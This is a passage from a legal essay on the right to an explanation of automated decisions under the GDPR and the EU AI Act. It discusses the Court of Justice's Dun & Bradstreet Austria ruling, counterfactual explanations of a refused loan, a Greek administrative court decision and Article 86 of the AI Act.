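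CK then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court, which noticed that the information Dun & Bradstreet had given her showed very good credit standing, while the operator had relied on profiling that rated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. An expert appointed by the court thought the company should disclose at least the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what Article 15(1)(h) required. It did not withdraw its questions after the *SCHUFA* judgment, because that ruling had not answered them.

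On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation". The right covers how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced for her. The judges compared several language versions, as Wachter and her co-authors had done, but concentrated on the words for "meaningful" and "logic". The versions suggested that the information must be relevant, useful and intelligible, and that "logic" includes the procedure and principles by which the controller used the data.

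The Court relied most heavily on the purpose of Article 15(1)(h), which is mainly to let people use their rights under Article 22(3) to comment on a decision and contest it. They cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court cited Recital 71 in support, but the right is enforceable because the Court found it in Article 15(1)(h) itself.

A controller cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. However complex the system, the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the controller used those data. The corresponding paragraph of the judgment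 does not contain those words, and the press release does not bind the Court. CK's results were contradictory, and Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it arrived at the one the operator relied on.

Trade secrets can limit what a person receives, but the company may not decide this alone. If it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests case by case. The Court of Justice found that the GDPR rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

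### What the ruling means for the scholars

The Court's ruling supports Selbst and Powles most. The Court based the right on the provision they had relied on and, like them, asked what people need to exercise their rights. Goodman and Flaxman were right that people would be able to ask for an explanation, but their short argument did not establish it.

The ruling contradicts Wachter and colleagues on Article 15. They had also rejected any link between the duties to inform and the safeguards in Article 22(3), but the Court interpreted the right of access in light of those safeguards. Their point about recitals still holds, since the Court used Recital 71 only to help interpret an article. Their warning that there is no general right to an explanation of every automated decision also holds. The judgment concerns decisions covered by Article 22(1) and leaves open what people can demand about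 other profiling.

Mitrou's conclusion still holds after the Court's judgment, as does her description of the right as a form of the right to information. Following the Norwegian regulator, she had also written that a controller must explain a decision so that the person can understand the result and exercise their rights, and the Court's test is very similar. However, Recital 71 alone would not have been enough to establish the right, and the judgment does not rely on accountability, one of her two principles. The Court cites no academic work, so its agreement with Mitrou is not evidence that she influenced it.

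The legal uncertainty that Edwards and Veale pointed to has shrunk, but their practical objection remains. In a case about a phone contract worth 10 euros a month, CK had a regulator's order and a final court decision in her favour by October 2019. More than five years later, the Court of Justice was still clarifying what the company owed her, and the court in Vienna then had to apply its answer.

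## How much must be explained when a system is opaque?

Mitrou's 2019 study gives several reasons why a controller may be unable or unwilling to explain an automated decision. Since the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, complexity no longer excuses a controller from explaining its decisions, so it matters which of these obstacles are real and how a lender could overcome them.

### Obstacles to an explanation

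The most basic obstacle is that a machine's reasoning may not be expressible in human terms. A credit model might combine hundreds of details about a loan applicant in a way that matches no reason a loan officer would recognise. Mitrou quotes the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which observed that even the designers of algorithms understand less and less of the logic behind the results. She adds that some systems involve randomness, which makes their results hard to reproduce. Others change continuously, so the model that refused an applicant in March may no longer exist when the applicant asks about it in May.

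Good record-keeping can deal with much of the randomness and change. If the lender stores the version of the model, the applicant's data and any random values the software generated, it can repeat the calculation, but it may still not understand the result.

Mitrou reports a disagreement about neural networks and does not settle it. The legal scholar Chris Reed thinks any explanation of a neural network's decision will be difficult, and perhaps impossible, to give. Paul Nemitz rejects this because researchers are already working on making AI interpretable. His argument, at least as Mitrou summarises it, is weak, since research on a problem does not show that anyone has solved it.

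The legal obstacles are trade secrets, intellectual property and certain public interests. Mitrou cites Datatilsynet, the Norwegian regulator, which says that a company may not use trade secrets to deny a person all access to data about her. The regulator thinks that in most cases the company can tell her what she needs to know to protect her interests without revealing its secrets.

Her main example of a public interest is preventing tax fraud. If taxpayers knew exactly which items on a return the authorities treat as signs of evasion, cheats could avoid those items and escape detection. The police may likewise not want to reveal how they choose which neighbourhoods to monitor. These are good reasons for hiding specific indicators that people can manipulate, but much weaker reasons for hiding the general logic of a system or refusing to tell an honest taxpayer which of her figures led an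 authority to decide against her.

Mitrou argues that even when a system is opaque, "meaningful information" has to be judged from the data subject's perspective. She cites the CNIL's advice to explain an algorithm's general logic in words instead of lines of code. Kuner and other data protection scholars, whom she also cites, similarly think a high-level, non-technical description is more likely to be meaningful. The loan applicant would learn little from the lender's source code and more from a short statement that the software compares her income and repayment history with those of past borrowers and gives the most weight to recent missed payments.

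A lender that cannot trace how its system reached a particular result can still disclose other useful facts. Mitrou takes a list from Nicholas Diakopoulos, a researcher on algorithmic accountability, that includes the role humans play, the source and reliability of the training data, the variables the model uses, and its margin of error. Most of this describes the system as a whole, so it would help an auditor more than the applicant.

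### Why labelled data do not make a model explainable

Mitrou also reports a claim that Article 22 makes unsupervised machine learning impractical. In supervised learning, developers train a model on examples labelled with the right answer, such as past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted". In unsupervised learning, the software looks for patterns in unlabelled data, for example by sorting customers into groups with similar spending habits. According to the claim, Article 22 requires explainable decisions, and without labels it may be impossible to trace how a system learned or explain its decisions.

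This confuses a model's training data with how the model works. A label records that a past borrower defaulted, but it does not explain why the model treats a new applicant as similar to that borrower.

Suppose a lender trains two models on the same labelled loans. One is a short decision tree, which sorts applicants by whether they have missed a payment and then by whether they earn less than a certain amount. Anyone can follow it. The other is a large neural network, which adjusts millions of internal numbers until its predictions fit the labels, and those numbers mean nothing to a reader. Both models are supervised, but only the decision tree is easy to explain. Some unsupervised methods are easy to explain too, such as a simple one that puts each customer in the group whose average income and spending are closest to hers.

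The word "supervised" may add to the confusion, because it refers to labelled training data, not to a person overseeing the model's decisions. Mitrou describes supervised learning as "supplemented by human oversight". She adds that other authors find even supervised models too hard to explain, which is a better guide to the law. A lender that wants to be able to explain its refusals should look at how complex its model is, whether or not the training data had labels.

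### Functional explainability

Vorras and Mitrou discuss opacity in *Unboxing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter subtitled "Algorithmic Transparency and/or a Right to Functional Explainability". The abstract does not define functional explainability. It describes a conflict between the wish to look inside the black box and the need to protect commercial secrets and intellectual property. According to the abstract, the chapter offers a "pragmatic explanation" of why the black box will not become another Pandora's box.

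The chapter's footnotes suggest what a pragmatic approach would involve. Greater transparency does not always require more data, according to a footnote comparing one of the chapter's definitions with the Council of Europe's term "effective transparency". According to another, individuals do not need to be able to evaluate complex matters themselves. They can take their complaints to experts and public institutions, especially courts, which have greater powers to investigate. Different groups, such as consumers, the media, regulators and courts, are therefore entitled to different amounts of information.

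Under such an arrangement, the loan applicant would receive a short account in plain language, while a regulator could inspect the model and a court could examine the lender's trade secrets. "Functional" might then mean that an explanation is good enough for its recipient's purpose. This is only an inference from the title and the notes.

Giving people different amounts of information protects secrets without putting the lender beyond scrutiny. But a regulator will usually look into a refusal only if somebody complains, and to complain, the applicant needs to know enough about her own case to suspect that something went wrong.

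### A counterfactual explanation of the refused loan

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, which Mitrou cites, proposes explaining a single decision with a counterfactual, which describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000.

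The method searches for the smallest change to a person's data that produces the result she wanted. In mathematical terms, it looks for altered data *x′* that make this sum as small as possible:

λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

*x* is the applicant's real data, *f*(*x′*) is the score the model would give the altered data, and *y′* is the score she needs. The first part of the sum is large if the altered data miss the target score. The second part, *d*, measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The search increases the weight λ until it finds altered data whose score is close enough to the target.

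To measure distance, the authors divide the change in each item by how much that item typically varies between people, and add up the results. An extra €5,000 of income therefore counts as a small change if incomes vary widely and a large one if most people earn about the same. The lender runs the search, and the applicant sees only the answer.

In an invented example, a lender's formula starts at 300 points and adds 5 points for every €1,000 of yearly income. It subtracts 30 points for each missed payment and 60 points if the applicant lives in an area where many borrowers have defaulted. Anyone with at least 400 points gets the loan. One applicant earns €32,000, has missed two payments and lives in such an area. Her score is 300 + 160 − 60 − 60 = 340, so the software refuses her.

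She is 60 points short, and any one of three changes would have been enough.

| Change, with everything else the same | New score | How the applicant could use the information |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €44,000 instead of €32,000 | 400 | Check the recorded income, or apply again if she earns more |
| No missed payments instead of two | 400 | Dispute the payments if they are not hers |
| An address in a different area | 400 | Question why her neighbours' defaults count against her |

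All three statements are true, but each gives her a different idea of why she was refused. Suppose the missed payments belong to somebody else. If the lender mentions only her income, she will probably conclude that she earns too little and never discover the mistake. If it mentions the payments, she can contest the refusal straight away.

The way the lender measures distance determines which statement the applicant receives. Suppose income typically varies by €8,000 and missed payments by one, and the lender counts a change of area as a distance of 3. The income change then has a distance of 1.5 and the missed payments a distance of 2, so the method reports income. If income typically varied by only €4,000, its distance would be 3 and the method would report the missed payments instead, even though the applicant's data and the formula would be the same.

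Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recognise that one counterfactual may not be enough, and suggest giving people several. That would solve the problem in this example, where three sentences cover every factor that counted against her. But a model with hundreds of variables could have a vast number of counterfactuals, and somebody would still have to choose which to give.

Even with all three statements, the applicant would not know whether the formula predicts defaults accurately, whether the lender had good reason to use her address or whether the area penalty mainly affects one ethnic group. She also could not count on getting a loan once she earned €44,000, because the lender might have changed its formula by then.

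Counterfactuals can expose discrimination directly. When the three authors tested their method on a neural network that predicted law students' grades, some explanations for black students listed being white as one of the necessary changes. A company that saw such a result would have a reason to examine its model, but also a motive to send the person a different counterfactual.

The method suits companies because it reveals little about their models. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice gave it some support by suggesting that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result could be sufficiently transparent and intelligible. The controller must still describe the procedure and principles it applied, so a single sentence about income would probably not satisfy the Court.

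*An Uninterpretable Right* raises a more fundamental objection. Its abstract calls rights to explanation a "reassuring but ultimately misleading response" to a mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. *The Right to Explanation*, a 2025 journal article, also names correlation-based logic as a barrier to understanding automated decisions. Mitrou had described this problem in her 2019 study, where she noted that an algorithm may find a correlation between two things without showing that one causes the other. For example, a model might rate a woman as a less suitable chief executive only because fewer women have had the opportunity to become one.

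A counterfactual partly avoids this objection. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused her, and the answer depends on what its software did with her data. A change of address would have changed her score, even if living in a certain area has never caused anyone to default. But a counterfactual cannot show that the refusal was justified. This may not matter legally for a private lender, which can often choose its own criteria, but a public authority has to justify its decision under the law.

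### Reasons for a public authority's decision

In her chapter of the 2026 study by Μήτρου and colleagues, Mitrou writes that the first and least disputed step in meeting this duty is for an authority to tell people that it has an AI system and will use it. She is not sure that this is enough to open the black box of an administrative decision. In 2019 she cited a similar point from a Council of Europe report, that a generic statement about the use of AI does little to prevent unfair uses of data.

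An authority must also give reasons, so that citizens and courts can check what it did. Mitrou thinks giving reasons is hardest when a decision rests on a statistical assessment and nobody can say clearly which criteria the system used or how much weight each one had. This is less of a problem if the system only prepares a decision for an official, but the official can give real reasons only if they can follow the process, at least afterwards, and justify the outcome.

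For instance, a benefits office might use software that marks a claim as suspicious without showing why. If an official rejects the claim because of the mark, the only honest reason she can give is that the computer flagged it, which is unlikely to be a ground for refusal under any benefits statute. But if the mark prompts her to examine the file and she finds undeclared income, she can base her reasons on that income, and how the software produced the mark no longer matters much.

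Mitrou also writes that it is almost impossible for a human to reconstruct and understand the complex operations of a machine-learning algorithm. Since she requires the official to follow the process, her position would rule out many such systems where officials have no independent grounds for a decision. She does not draw that conclusion, but calls on the legislature to guarantee explainability, transparency, fair treatment and accountability without stopping a development she considers beneficial to the administration.

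Mitrou cites as legal authority decision 1206/2024 of the Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court. The administration had argued that nobody could expect reasons for decisions based on automated data processing, because nobody could dispute the scientific reliability of the process. Mitrou reports that the court rejected this argument, confirmed that giving reasons is part of the rule of law, and connected the duty with transparency, legality and effective judicial protection.

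Prokopis Pavlopoulos, a former Greek president and professor of administrative law, describes the facts in his article on the ruling, *Ο δικαστικός έλεγχος της νομιμότητας ατομικών διοικητικών πράξεων* ("Judicial review of the legality of individual administrative acts") (2024). A civil engineer had applied for a grant to buy design software and equipment. In April 2010 the ministry turned her down because she had scored 33.60 points and the cut-off was 76.096. She objected that the ministry had not broken down the score, and that someone must have made an obvious mistake in evaluating her proposal or transferring her data. The ministry replied that a mathematical formula had produced the score without human involvement, so a miscalculation was not logically possible.

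That reply did not address her point, since a formula can calculate correctly and still give the wrong result if someone enters the wrong data. According to Millet News' *State obliged to justify decisions based on automated data processing, CoS rules* (2024), the court required the ministry to set out the key stages of its calculation and the variables it had used. The applicant could then see whether she met the legal conditions, and a judge could review the decision.

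Pavlopoulos thinks the principle applies to the most advanced technology, including large neural networks. The court's reasoning supports him, because the court did not make the duty depend on the type of software. But the case concerned a formula, whose stages and variables a ministry can easily list. The decision does not show what an authority would have to write if it had used a neural network, whose calculation has no stages that an applicant could follow. Mitrou mentions neither the formula nor this difficulty.

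### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act contains its own right to an explanation, this time in an article (*Article 86*). A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system, of the system's role in a decision about her and of the decision's main elements.

The right covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, and she must consider that effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

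Article 86 differs from the right under the GDPR in several ways:

- **Human involvement.** The GDPR right that the Court recognised concerns solely automated decisions. Article 86 also applies when a person decides on the basis of the system's output, so it would cover a refusal that a loan officer had seriously reviewed.
- **Technology.** Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 requires an AI system, and the Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The formula that rejected the Greek engineer would therefore probably fall outside it.
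- **Content.** The GDPR right concerns how the controller used the person's data to reach a result. Article 86 concerns the part that the system played and the main elements of the decision, which in a reviewed refusal should include the loan officer's own grounds.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. If software alone refuses the loan, the applicant would normally rely on the GDPR, so the AI Act helps her mainly when a human took part in the decision.

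The AI Act does not define a "clear and meaningful" explanation. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the GDPR's definition of the right to explanation applies to the AI Act too. If that is right, the Court's standard from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would also apply to Article 86. BEUC also asks the EU for guidelines to make explanations useful to consumers and to link them to enforcement and redress.

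Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether anyone can use the new right yet. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems in Chapter III of the Act, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those rules will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* shows that the amending regulation did not change Article 86, which belongs to a different chapter.

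The loan applicant could argue that the right is therefore already in force. Annex III lists credit scoring, and a lender can explain a refusal without a technical standard. The lender could answer that the rule classifying the listed systems as high-risk is in the postponed chapter, so none of them legally counts as high-risk before December 2027.

The transitional rules give the lender another argument. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III rules take effect only if the systems' design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts a lender that uses a credit-scoring system already on the market by then, and the exemption could last for years after 2027. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.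 As of December 2026, an applicant whom software alone has refused can rely much more safely on Article 15 of the GDPR than on the Act.
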